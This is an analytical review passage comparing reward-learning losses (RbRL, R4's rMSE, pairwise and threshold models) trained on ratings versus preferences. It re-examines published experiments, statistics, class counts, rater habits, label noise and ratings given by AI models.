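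Some language-model datasets record the kind of harm separately from its severity. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labels 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with preferences in which annotators weighed the two against each other. An answer counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 19 categories (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025), so a developer who keeps only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would lose the distinctions between kinds of harm.

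Separate ratings don't necessarily make a reward model better at ranking answers. Wang's annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model that learned all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of a model that learned only helpfulness. The researchers also preferred the single rating because the attributes can conflict, and combining them requires weights. However, RewardBench tests only which answer a model prefers, so it doesn't measure whether the model can identify an answer as well written but false.

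The choice of which answers to rate also matters. *DUALVIEW* (2026) uses conversations in which people rated a chatbot's response on seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity. In each conversation, these ratings cover only the response to the opening message that the participant rated highest. The rejected responses, which probably contain more errors, have no attribute ratings, so a model trained on such data would have few examples of the errors it needs to distinguish.

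### Using rated clips to train the policy

Wu and colleagues keep the RbRL reward model but also use the rated clips directly when they train the policy. They fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution, described by an average and a spread, to the states and actions in each class of clips except the highest, and another to those of the current policy. They measure the policy's distance from each of these classes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Training is meant to increase these distances as well as the predicted return. The lowest class has a weight of 1, and each higher class has about half the weight of the one below, so the agent should move furthest from the worst behaviour.

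This adds information about what the clips in each class look like, but it doesn't separate errors within a class. If half of the "bad" clips show falls and half show standing still, their average lies halfway between the two. A policy that falls is then as far from the average as one that stands still, as long as their behaviour varies by the same amount. In the tennis example, the method can treat the missed ball as worse than the ball that lands out only if the rater gives it a lower rating.

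The experiments compared the method with plain RbRL on six simulated control tasks, with three to six rating classes and ten runs per setting. The table shows average returns under each task's own reward function for three and six classes.

| Task | RbRL, 3 classes | Multi-level, 3 classes | RbRL, 6 classes | Multi-level, 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 342 | 395 | 307 | 382 |
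| Ball-in-cup | 706 | 856 | 829 | 874 |
| Finger-spin | 531 | 519 | 560 | 646 |
| HalfCheetah | 163 | 261 | 235 | 304 |
| Walker | 633 | 724 | 798 | 825 |
| Quadruped | 454 | 420 | 200 | 307 |

The multi-level method had the higher average in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and scale. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but their consistent direction suggests that the extra term helps. More classes did not always lead to a better policy. On Quadruped, the multi-level method with six classes did worse than plain RbRL with three.

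The two exceptions are Finger-spin and Quadruped with three classes. Wu and colleagues attribute them to low-rated clips that form a "broad, undifferentiated group", which the method pushes the policy away from uniformly. This explanation fits the problem with the average, but the evidence for it is weak because the differences of 12 and 34 points are well within the standard errors, and the other four tasks improved with the same three classes.

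The largest reported improvement, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is probably a mistake, because its average and standard error (742.05 ± 50.99) are identical to those for Walker with four classes. The printed formulas also contain two reversed signs. The two errors cancel for the averages, which still move apart. They don't cancel for the spreads, so the formula would make those more alike. The software may not have these errors. The paper also doesn't report who gave the ratings or how many there were, so we can't tell from its results how well the method would work with a person's ratings.

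## Which loss has produced better policies?

The first comparison between RbRL and learning from preferences used simulated raters. White and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Walker with 1,000 labels and Quadruped with 2,000, and averaged ten runs per setting. Their simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher true return. To rate single clips, it divided the range of possible returns into equal parts, one per rating class.

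RbRL did better than the preference method on Walker with five or six classes, and on Quadruped with two or three. The paper reports no number of classes at which RbRL did better on both tasks, so an engineer choosing the number in advance couldn't have counted on an advantage. Dividing the returns equally may also have helped RbRL, because its loss tends to space the classes evenly. On the other hand, each preference counted as one label, although the rater saw two clips.

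In White's user study, each of 20 participants spent 30 minutes giving ratings, using only two rating classes, and 30 minutes giving preferences, so the methods were compared on equal time rather than equal numbers of labels. At the study's average speeds, 30 minutes yields about 420 ratings or 260 preferences. RbRL did about as well as the preference method on Cheetah, a running robot, and at least as well on Swimmer. Its lead was clearer among the three best participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because they were selected by their results. A third group taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Both methods succeeded, and White's group judged the RbRL backflip to be closer to what they wanted.

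Luu and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback using Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model, as the rater. Their variant of RbRL had the highest success rate on six of seven groups of tasks. The preference method matched it at opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in a simulated kitchen, where 1,500 queries were split among 20 tasks. This left only 75 comparisons per task, and the method discarded any that Gemini answered with "unsure". Luu's group had also improved the prompt that asked Gemini to analyse the clips, so the kind of feedback may not explain the whole difference.

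### How far tuning alone can move RbRL

Rose and colleagues varied the settings of the RbRL method, again with simulated ratings. The next table shows the lowest and highest average returns in some of their experiments. Dropout switches off random parts of the reward network during training, and the learning rate sets the size of each training step.

| Setting varied | Task and number of classes | Lowest return | Highest return |
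|---|---|---|---|
| $k$, from 0.1 to 10 | Walker, 2 | 839 ($k=10$) | 923 ($k=1$) |
| | Quadruped, 6 | 228 ($k=0.1$) | 478 ($k=1$) |
| | Cheetah, 2 | 372 ($k=0.5$) | 481 ($k=1$) |
| Dropout, from 0 to 30% | Walker, 6 | 627 (10%) | 850 (5%) |
| | Quadruped, 6 | 321 (25%) | 551 (5%) |
| | Cheetah, 2 | 466 (30%) | 584 (none) |
| Learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.0005 | Walker, 2 | 356 (0.00001) | 639 (0.0005) |
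| | Walker, 6 | 415 (0.00001) | 791 (0.0003) |

Changing the network's activation function also had a large effect. On Cheetah with two classes, replacing tanh with arctan raised the return from 130 to almost 300. Rose's group then combined the settings that had worked best, and the returns were equal to or better than those with the original settings. They chose and tested the combination on the same three tasks, though, so it might help less on a new one.

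The results are also inconsistent across experiments. Walker with two classes scored at least 839 for every value of $k$, but only 564 in the dropout experiment when dropout was off, and at most 639 in the learning-rate experiment. The paper, which is labeled as work in progress, doesn't explain this gap of at least 200 points. The gap is larger than many of the effects the experiments measure, and several of the experiments used only three runs.

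Rose and colleagues also tested a slightly modified loss that uses only a clip's squared distance from the middle of each bin. This version had the higher average return in 13 of the 30 combinations of task, number of classes and $k$, so the change made no consistent difference.

Luu's group made a larger change, which had a larger effect. On three robot-arm tasks, they removed their additions to RbRL one at a time. Replacing cross-entropy with the mean absolute error improved results the most, and putting every class in each batch helped further, mainly on two of the tasks. Each result averages only three runs, and the mean absolute error may help less when the ratings are accurate. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* also reports higher returns after adding a regression to the RbRL loss. An untuned RbRL is therefore a weak baseline for judging a new loss.

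### R4 and RbRL on the same ratings

Kharyal and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of rMSE and the RbRL loss, using fixed datasets. They recorded trajectories while an agent learned from the true reward, sorted them into four or six classes by true return, and put equal numbers from each class into the dataset. They then trained the same kind of reward network on these ratings with each loss. For each reward model, they trained a new agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

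| Task | Classes | R4, final return | RbRL, final return | p, final return | p, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 4 | 9212 ± 273 | 8486 ± 1240 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 3638 ± 1116 | 1746 ± 1380 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Learning speed here means the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent improves early. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

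R4 had the better average on both measures in all three tasks. Kharyal and colleagues claim that each task improved significantly on at least one measure, with p below 0.03, but the p-values for Reacher in their table are 0.040 and 0.053. Since they tested two measures per task, a cautious reader would use a threshold of 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, the differences in learning speed are significant for Inverted Double Pendulum and Half Cheetah, but neither measure is significant for Reacher. With five seeds, a real difference can easily miss the threshold, so the results suggest a modest but fairly consistent advantage for rMSE.

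Class imbalance can't explain the advantage, because the datasets had equal numbers of clips in every class. A more likely explanation is that RbRL pushes the clips in the top class towards the same predicted return, so the agent gains little by improving once it reaches that class. The researchers measured only the policies and didn't test this explanation. Their lists of settings also omit the value of $k$ for RbRL, and Rose's experiments show that $k$ can change the return considerably.

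### Six tasks with new feedback during training

In a second set of experiments, the agent kept producing new clips and a simulated rater kept judging them. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from preferences: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. The table gives the average final return over five runs.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
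| walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 did better than RbRL on four tasks and about as well on the two quadruped tasks. It also had a higher average than every preference method on every task. On the quadruped tasks, both rating methods did much better than all three preference methods, so the choice between ratings and preferences seems to have mattered more there than the choice between rMSE and the RbRL loss.

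The paper overstates how certain these differences are. For example, it reports a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between the final returns of R4 and QPA on walker-walk. R4 averages 737 with a standard deviation of 173, and QPA averages 627 with a standard deviation of 199. With five runs per method, the p-value should be about 0.4. The reported value matches a test with about 50 results per method, as if ten measurements from each run counted as independent runs. Two other p-values, 0.267 and 0.225 for the comparisons with RbRL on the quadruped tasks, also match a test with about 50 results per method.

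These recalculations use the paper's printed averages and standard deviations but are not from the paper itself. With five results per method and the paper's significance threshold of 0.0125, R4 has a significantly higher final return than all four other methods only on humanoid-stand. Its return is significantly higher than RbRL's on walker-walk, cheetah-run and humanoid-stand, but not on walker-stand, where the p-value is about 0.03.

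The paper's text also states that R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three tasks, but by the p-values in its tables this is true only of humanoid-stand. Still, the preference methods had lower averages than R4 on all six tasks, so R4 as a whole probably did better than they did in this setup.

### What else differed besides the loss

R4 collects more feedback early in training, selects clips by its own rule and changes its rating classes as the agent improves. RbRL and the preference methods kept their usual schedules and selection rules. Any of these differences could have contributed to the results.

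Kharyal and colleagues removed the feedback schedule, the selection rule or both from R4 on three tasks. On two tasks, R4 did about as well without either. Keeping one of the two was enough to maintain performance, and using both improved it slightly. Giving the other methods R4's feedback schedule left their performance unchanged or made it worse. The schedule and selection rule therefore probably explain only a small part of R4's lead. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the changing classes, and no run combines the rest of R4 with the RbRL loss.

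The budget also counted one comparison as one rating, although a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison. But a rating could contain much more information. For walker-walk, the simulated rater's scale had 16 classes for the first 40 ratings and ten afterwards, so each rating could contain up to 4 bits at first and 3.3 later, compared with 1 for a strict preference. Few people could rate clips that finely without mistakes, so R4's lead over the preference methods might shrink with human raters.

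RbRL's very low scores in these runs are hard to blame on the loss alone. It reached only 77 on walker-walk, whereas Rose and colleagues reported returns between 356 and 931 for RbRL on a Walker task, and plain RbRL also did far better in Wu and colleagues' multi-level experiments. Both groups' training setups differed from the one used here (Rose's used PPO instead of SAC), so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but several of their RbRL results are higher than R4's 737.

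One possible cause is that good clips are scarce early in training, which led to the single-class batches that caused problems for Luu's group. R4 avoids such batches because it samples every class in each draw. Part of R4's lead in the online experiments may therefore come from balanced sampling, which RbRL can also use.

### A better ranking did not always mean a better policy

Kharyal and colleagues also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each reward model ranked the trajectories from training. The coefficient is 1 when the learned and true rewards rank the trajectories identically and −1 when the rankings are opposite. The next table pairs each coefficient with the policy's final return.

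| Method | walker-walk: coefficient, return | cheetah-run: coefficient, return | humanoid-stand: coefficient, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72, 737 | 0.60, 748 | 0.63, 537 |
| QPA | 0.65, 627 | 0.81, 502 | 0.15, 6 |
| SURF | 0.54, 367 | 0.84, 496 | 0.16, 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47, 246 | 0.88, 464 | 0.35, 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26, 77 | 0.02, 111 | −0.01, 5 |

On walker-walk, ranking the five methods by coefficient gives the same order as ranking them by return, but on cheetah-run the order of the best four is reversed. PEBBLE had the highest coefficient on cheetah-run, 0.88, but its policy had a return of 464, while R4's policy had a return of 748 with a coefficient of 0.60. If the coefficient counts pairs as Kendall's rank correlation does, and there are no ties, PEBBLE's reward model put 94% of pairs in the right order and R4's put 80%.

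There are several possible reasons for this. Each method's agent produces different trajectories, so the coefficients may come from ranking problems of different difficulty. If R4's agent quickly learned to run well, many of its trajectories would have similar returns and be hard to rank, whereas an agent that improved slowly would produce many pairs that are easy to rank. The coefficient also weights pairs of poor trajectories as heavily as pairs of excellent ones, although late in training the agent mostly has to choose between good ones. Finally, two reward models can give whole trajectories the same returns but distribute the reward differently over the steps, which can make one easier to learn from.

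A coefficient near zero is easier to interpret. On cheetah-run and humanoid-stand, RbRL's reward model had almost no relation to the true reward, and its policies failed. This suggests that the model hadn't learned the order of the classes at all. Spacing the classes evenly or erasing the differences within them wouldn't produce this result, because a model with those faults can still rank the classes correctly.

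### Policies trained on people's ratings

R4 also did better than RbRL when the ratings came from people. Seven of the eight participants rated Reacher, in which a robot arm has to move its tip to a target and stay there, and six rated Hopper. The researchers used 100 ratings from each person on each task, trained five reward models per person and trained a separate agent on each model.

| Task | R4, final return | RbRL, final return | p |
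|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

These differences are large compared with the variation, and R4 also learned faster on both tasks. The main limitation is the small number of raters. Seven people gave ratings, but the test statistic for Reacher matches a test on five results per method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The study included no preference method, so it can't confirm R4's lead over PEBBLE, SURF and QPA.

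Doing better than RbRL also doesn't mean that the policy was good. The Reacher clips that people rated had an average true return of −13.3, and the worst had −45.0. Each clip lasted a full episode, so these returns are comparable with those of the trained policies. R4's policies did worse on average than the clips people had watched, and RbRL's did about as badly as the worst clip. The raters may have valued something that the true reward doesn't measure, since their instructions emphasised slow and controlled movement, but by the task's own reward neither loss recovered the quality of behaviour already in the data. (For Hopper, the clips stopped after 200 steps while episodes could last 1,000, so the same check isn't possible.)

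### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have trained a threshold model, a pairwise loss and rMSE on the same ratings. R4 dates from 2026, and no independent replications or later papers using it appear to exist yet.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question for threshold models and pairwise comparisons. It learns a probability distribution over reward functions from several kinds of simulated feedback, using a threshold model for five-class ratings and a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. The next table scales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Both experiments used 64 labels on the three grid worlds and 256 on LunarLander. Acrobot and CartPole had 256 labels in the first experiment and 64 in the second.

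| Task | First experiment: comparisons | First experiment: ratings | Second experiment: comparisons | Second experiment: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 41 | 59 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 59 | 70 | 65 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 60 | 75 | 59 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CartPole | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 48 | 57 | 48 | 57 |

In the first experiment, comparisons did better on all three grids and ratings did better on the other three tasks. But on the grid with a cliff, the score for ratings rose from 41 to 62 in the second experiment with the same number of labels. On Acrobot, comparisons did much better with 64 labels than with 256. Tuning and chance therefore affected the results about as much as the choice of feedback did. Also, by the paper's formulas, the simulated raters' random error had five times the scale when they rated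 as when they compared.

The accuracy of the reward model was a poor guide to how well the policy performed here, as Kharyal's coefficients were. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one with EPIC, a score that ignores differences in scale and other changes that don't affect the best policy. On the grid with a trap, ratings and comparisons gave almost the same distance (0.62 and 0.63), but in the first experiment their policies scored 60 and 78.

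These results can't show which loss makes better use of a given set of ratings, because the ratings and comparisons were separate labels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also treats ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons as different kinds of feedback.

The missing experiment wouldn't require new raters, because Kharyal and colleagues released their code and the human data, including the trajectories, each person's ratings and the true returns. Researchers could fit every loss to one person's ratings, using the same network, including every class in each batch, and putting the same effort into tuning each loss. A pairwise hinge loss with a margin of ε would be especially useful to include, because it has the same solutions as rMSE but no plateau. If it produced policies as good as rMSE's, R4's advantage over RbRL would not depend on soft ranks.

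## How do the number of classes and raters' habits affect each loss?

The result of such a comparison could also depend on who gave the ratings. Someone who uses twelve classes, gives the top one only once and grows stricter over time produces very different data from someone who sorts clips evenly into three. (The calculations on invented data in this section are derived here, not taken from a paper.)

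### How many classes should the scale have?

In a test by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of the running robot Cheetah on scales of two to eight classes. Scales with three to seven classes led to better policies than scales with two or eight. White's group explains that a person can attach a meaning to each class on a short scale but struggles to do so on a long one. The test used only one expert rater and three training runs per scale, so it is weak evidence for any particular limit, but it fits Miller's finding that people reliably distinguish only about six or seven levels.

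A scale with more classes gives finer information, but the rater uses it less consistently. To see how these effects combine, suppose that clip quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the rater's impression is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that all classes are equally wide.

| Classes | Ratings in the correct class | Average information per rating | Maximum for a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|
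| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 90% | 1.30 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 5 | 80% | 1.74 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 2.09 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 20 | 29% | 2.26 bits | 4.32 bits |

With 20 classes, most ratings are wrong, but each still carries slightly more information than with ten because the errors never exceed two classes. So imprecise perception alone doesn't make a long scale worse than a short one. A long scale does harm if the rater loses track of where the classes begin, or if the loss treats a rating one class off as a serious error.

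In White's experiments, more classes improved RbRL on Walker but made it worse on Quadruped, even though the simulated rater never made a mistake. Neither explanation above seems to account for this. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the evenly spaced cut points they used to generate the ratings. Rose and colleagues attribute it to class imbalance, because the algorithm collects ratings early, when a random policy produces few good clips.

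Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of classes on Reacher and found that R4 performed consistently, while RbRL's results depended heavily on the number. Their other offline datasets had equal numbers of clips in every class. If this one did too, class imbalance can't explain RbRL's sensitivity. Another possible cause is $k$, because the same value implies a less reliable rater when there are more classes. An engineer who finds that RbRL gets worse with more classes should therefore adjust $k$ before concluding that there are too many.

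### Are ratings easier to give?

The 20 participants in White's user study gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute, so a preference took about 60% longer than a rating. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. In a questionnaire, participants described preferences as more demanding and more discouraging and thought they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two methods equally.

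These results apply to a very easy rating task, with only two classes and clips lasting one to two seconds. Choosing between a 6 and a 7 out of 10 could take longer than choosing between good and bad.

Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose their own scales and measured their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The average was 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). This suggests that people find longer scales manageable, but no one gave preferences as a comparison, and participants could skip any clip they were unsure about. The number of responses is also unclear. Three of the eight participants finished before the researchers introduced the questionnaire, leaving five, but the printed averages fit seven responses, so some people may have completed it twice.

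Evidence from translation, however, suggests that comparisons are easier than ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 people rate machine translations on a five-point scale and 14 people compare pairs. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), the comparisons scored 5.69 and the ratings 4.8. The raters mainly struggled to weigh different types of error against each other, which someone would also have to do to rate a fall and standing still on one scale.

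Finer feedback can be worth the extra effort. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory over another. They found it slightly easier to simply choose one, but the slider improved learning considerably.

White's group also worries that tired raters become inconsistent. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares judgments of text and audio, found that ratings stayed stable as people worked through the items and got faster. However, its raters weren't teaching an agent whose behaviour changed as they rated it.

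### People use the same scale differently

Participants in the R4 study used between four and twelve classes, with an average of just over six. Even people who share a fixed scale use it differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave an extreme score (1 or 5) in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%.

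This becomes a problem when several people's ratings train one reward model. Suppose a strict rater calls the robot that walks well "okay", while a lenient rater calls the one that walks poorly "good". Each rater may be consistent, but poor walking ranks above good walking in the combined ratings.

The way to correct for differences in raters' habits depends on the loss. For a pairwise loss, an engineer can form pairs only from clips that the same person rated. For rMSE, they can take each draw from one person's ratings. A threshold model can share the hidden score across raters but learn separate cut points for each one. RbRL could compute separate boundaries for each person.

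For regression, differences in raters' strictness are usually corrected by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. When Kreutzer and colleagues did this, agreement between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on comparisons was 0.24. The correction assumes that all raters saw clips of similar quality. If one person rates early in training and another rates late, it removes real progress along with the difference in strictness.

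Kharyal and colleagues avoided the problem by training separate reward models for each participant. They also found that people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, which they take as a sign that people value things the task's reward doesn't measure. The same pattern would appear if people rated inconsistently. Showing each person some clips twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

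When Kreutzer's group repeated some items, people's agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which studied computer-generated gestures, used a different measure and found significantly lower agreement between raters for ratings (0.62) than for comparisons (0.77). So a comparison may be more reliable than a rating even where it takes longer.

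Raters' judgments can also depend on whether they see responses one at a time or in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores for language-model responses both ways, and the results were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses side by side. An engineer who refines ratings with comparisons, as White and colleagues propose, may therefore be combining two different standards.

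### When some classes are rare

Some participants in the R4 study put only one clip in a class. For example, a rater might call 80 clips "bad", 19 "okay" and one "good". How much a single clip like this influences the reward model depends on the loss.

| Loss | Terms that involve the single "good" clip |
|---|---|
| RbRL, threshold model or regression | 1 of 100 clips |
| Pairwise loss | 99 of 1,619 pairs (6%) |
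| rMSE | every draw |

Kharyal and colleagues list 15,000 updates with 64 draws each for their offline experiments on Reacher. With those settings, the only clip in its class would appear in 960,000 draws, 80 times as often as each of the "bad" clips. This repetition helps if the clip is the first good behaviour the agent has produced. If the rater pressed the wrong button, the mistake is in every draw. Even if the rating is right, a network trained on one example so often may learn its accidental features, such as where the robot started. Merging very small classes with their neighbours would reduce these risks, but each merge would remove one distinction between ratings.

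In RbRL, rare classes get narrow bins. Suppose an untrained model spreads the predicted returns evenly, and the rater has put 80% of clips in "bad" and 10% each in "okay" and "good". The boundaries then fall at 0.8 and 0.9. With $k = 30$, the highest-scoring clip has odds of only 1.8 to 1 of being "good" rather than "okay", compared with almost 800 to 1 if the three classes were equally common. So at the start of training, the loss hardly separates the two classes that the agent most needs to tell apart.

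In the extreme case, every clip in the dataset is rated "bad". White's rule gives unused classes bins of zero width, so the bins for "okay" and "good" shrink to a point at 1. Normalisation always places the highest-scoring clip at that point, where the formula gives each of the three ratings a probability of one third. Training therefore keeps pushing down whichever clip currently scores highest, however similar the clips are. By contrast, the model learns nothing from a strict pairwise loss or rMSE until a second class appears.

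The rater's strictness also affects the balance between classes. Rose and colleagues simulated stricter and more lenient raters on Cheetah by dividing the scale below a maximum of 15, 20, 25 or 30 into equal parts. RbRL did best with a maximum of 25 for two classes and 20 for six. A rater can't be expected to know which level of strictness suits the algorithm.

### Standards that change during training

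A rater may call a robot that only stays upright "good" in the first hour and "poor" in the third, once it has learned to walk. If the rater's standards rise with the robot's ability, an early clip rated "good" can be worse than a late clip rated "okay". Whichever loss is used, the reward function is then trained on labels that put those two clips in the wrong order.

R4 changes its classes on purpose, to imitate this behaviour. For walker-walk, the simulated rater used these cut points on the true return:

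- For the first 40 ratings: every 10 points from 0 to 60, then 80, 100, 150 and 200, then every 100 points up to 600, and finally 800 and 1,000.
- Afterwards: 0, 30, 60, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 800 and 1,000.

The change merges the ten lowest classes into four and leaves the other classes unchanged. It never reverses the order of two clips, because a program applies both sets of cut points to the true return, but a person whose standards drift could reverse it.

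The cut points also contain information about magnitude that a person's ratings wouldn't supply. At first, eight of the 16 classes cover returns below 100, a tenth of the range. When predicted returns are close together, rMSE tends to space the classes evenly, so it favours a reward model in which improving from 0 to 100 counts as much as improving from 100 to 1,000. After the merger, three classes lie below 100 and seven above it. The designer's choice of cut points has therefore changed how much early progress counts relative to late progress. RbRL and regression on class numbers would be affected in the same way, while a strict pairwise loss would depend less directly on the cut points.

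An engineer can try to keep human raters' standards steady. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier clips with their scores next to each new clip. Two have the closest predicted returns, and two show the most similar movements. Users can also revise the earlier scores. In a small test with a simulated robot arm that presses a button, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. However, rating a clip alongside four others takes some of the effort of a comparison.

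A rater may also need a new class for behaviour worse than anything seen so far. R4 handles this easily because a new bottom class moves every other class up one position without changing their order. Kharyal and colleagues argue that RbRL is harder to extend. Its boundaries adapt automatically, but $k$ would need adjusting.

### What wrong ratings do

Kharyal's group also analysed what rMSE learns when ratings contain random errors. Let $\mu$ be the average rating that a clip would receive if people rated it many times, and $\hat R$ its soft rank. The error splits into two parts, $\hat R - c = (\hat R - \mu) + (\mu - c)$. After squaring and averaging over the possible ratings $c$, the product of the two parts vanishes, because $c$ equals $\mu$ on average. This leaves

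$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat R - c)^2\bigr] = (\hat R - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The model can't change the variance of the ratings, so the loss is lowest when the soft rank equals the average rating. For example, if people call a clip "bad" (0) 10% of the time, "okay" (1) 70% and "good" (2) 20%, its best soft rank is 1.1. Kharyal and colleagues conclude that rMSE still learns the right order as long as better clips get higher average ratings. Regression on class numbers has the same property.

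The paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out one feature of R4. Each draw takes one clip from every class, and those classes contain the noisy ratings. Suppose again there are 80 "bad", 10 "okay" and 10 "good" ratings. Ten of the clips show the robot moving by somersaults, which raters call "bad" six times and "good" four times. Their average rating is 0.8, lower than the average of 1 for clips that everyone calls "okay".

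However, somersaults fill the "good" place in 40% of draws and the "bad" place in only 7.5%, because "good" ratings are rarer and R4 reuses them more. If all somersaults get the same predicted return and the ranks are exact, the average rMSE is 0.065 when the model ranks somersaults above "okay" walking and 0.28 when it ranks them below. R4's loss is therefore lower for the order that contradicts the average ratings. Regression would rank somersaults below "okay" walking, and so would a pairwise loss, because "okay" walking wins 60 of its 100 comparisons with them. The guarantee about average ratings can thus fail when some classes are rare and people disagree about a particular kind of clip, though this example doesn't show which order is right.

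Kharyal and colleagues tested noise on the Inverted Double Pendulum by moving a share of the ratings one class up or down at random. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as RbRL with 10% changed.

Errors of one class do limited damage to the order of the clips, even when 80% of ratings are wrong. At that error rate, two clips from neighbouring classes in the middle of the scale are rated in the right order 68% of the time, tied 16% of the time and reversed 16% of the time. Clips two classes apart can be tied but never reversed. At an error rate of 10%, only about one in 400 pairs from neighbouring classes is reversed.

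RbRL's failure at 10% is therefore surprising. With a large $k$ and even bins, its loss is close to a squared error, which should also average out small errors in both directions. The value of $k$, which is unreported, may have contributed, and the test covers only one task. The test also provides little evidence about strict raters, drifting standards or disagreements like the one over somersaults, where the errors don't cancel.

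Asking several people to rate each clip would reduce the effect of random errors, but the cost rises quickly. *Same Words, Different Judgments* estimates that audio judgments need three to four raters per item for moderate reliability, and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as using a single rater.

### Ratings from AI models

The number of classes also matters when an AI model does the rating. Luu and colleagues found that when Gemini 1.5 Pro rated clips, using four classes led to worse policies than using two or three on both tasks they tested. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or not, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be partly open. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so newer models may be able to use longer scales consistently.

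For household tasks, Luu's group defined the classes in the prompt. "Bad" meant that the robot hadn't completed the task, "good" meant that it had, and "average" covered partial completion and steps that seemed critical for success. Applying the same written definitions to every clip should reduce drift in the ratings, although the model can still misinterpret a clip.

To deal with wrong ratings, Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common alternative to their mean absolute error that replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. With three classes and a smoothing rate of 10%, a clip rated "good" has a target probability of 93% for "good" and 3% for each of the others. Smoothing didn't help on the drawer task, and they suggest that the true error rate is hard to estimate. Smoothing also ignores the order of the classes, because it treats "bad" and "average" as equally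 likely mistakes for "good".

The ratings were good enough to train a physical robot arm. The arm learned from 50 human demonstrations that Gemini had rated, and it opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when the only reward came at the end of each demonstration and 23% when it just imitated them. But a model may make the same mistake every time it rates a certain kind of clip, for example if it can't detect from one image whether the gripper is holding an object. More ratings from the same model wouldn't average out this error, and neither a balanced batch nor a more tolerant loss would reveal it, so a person would have to check a sample of each kind of clip.
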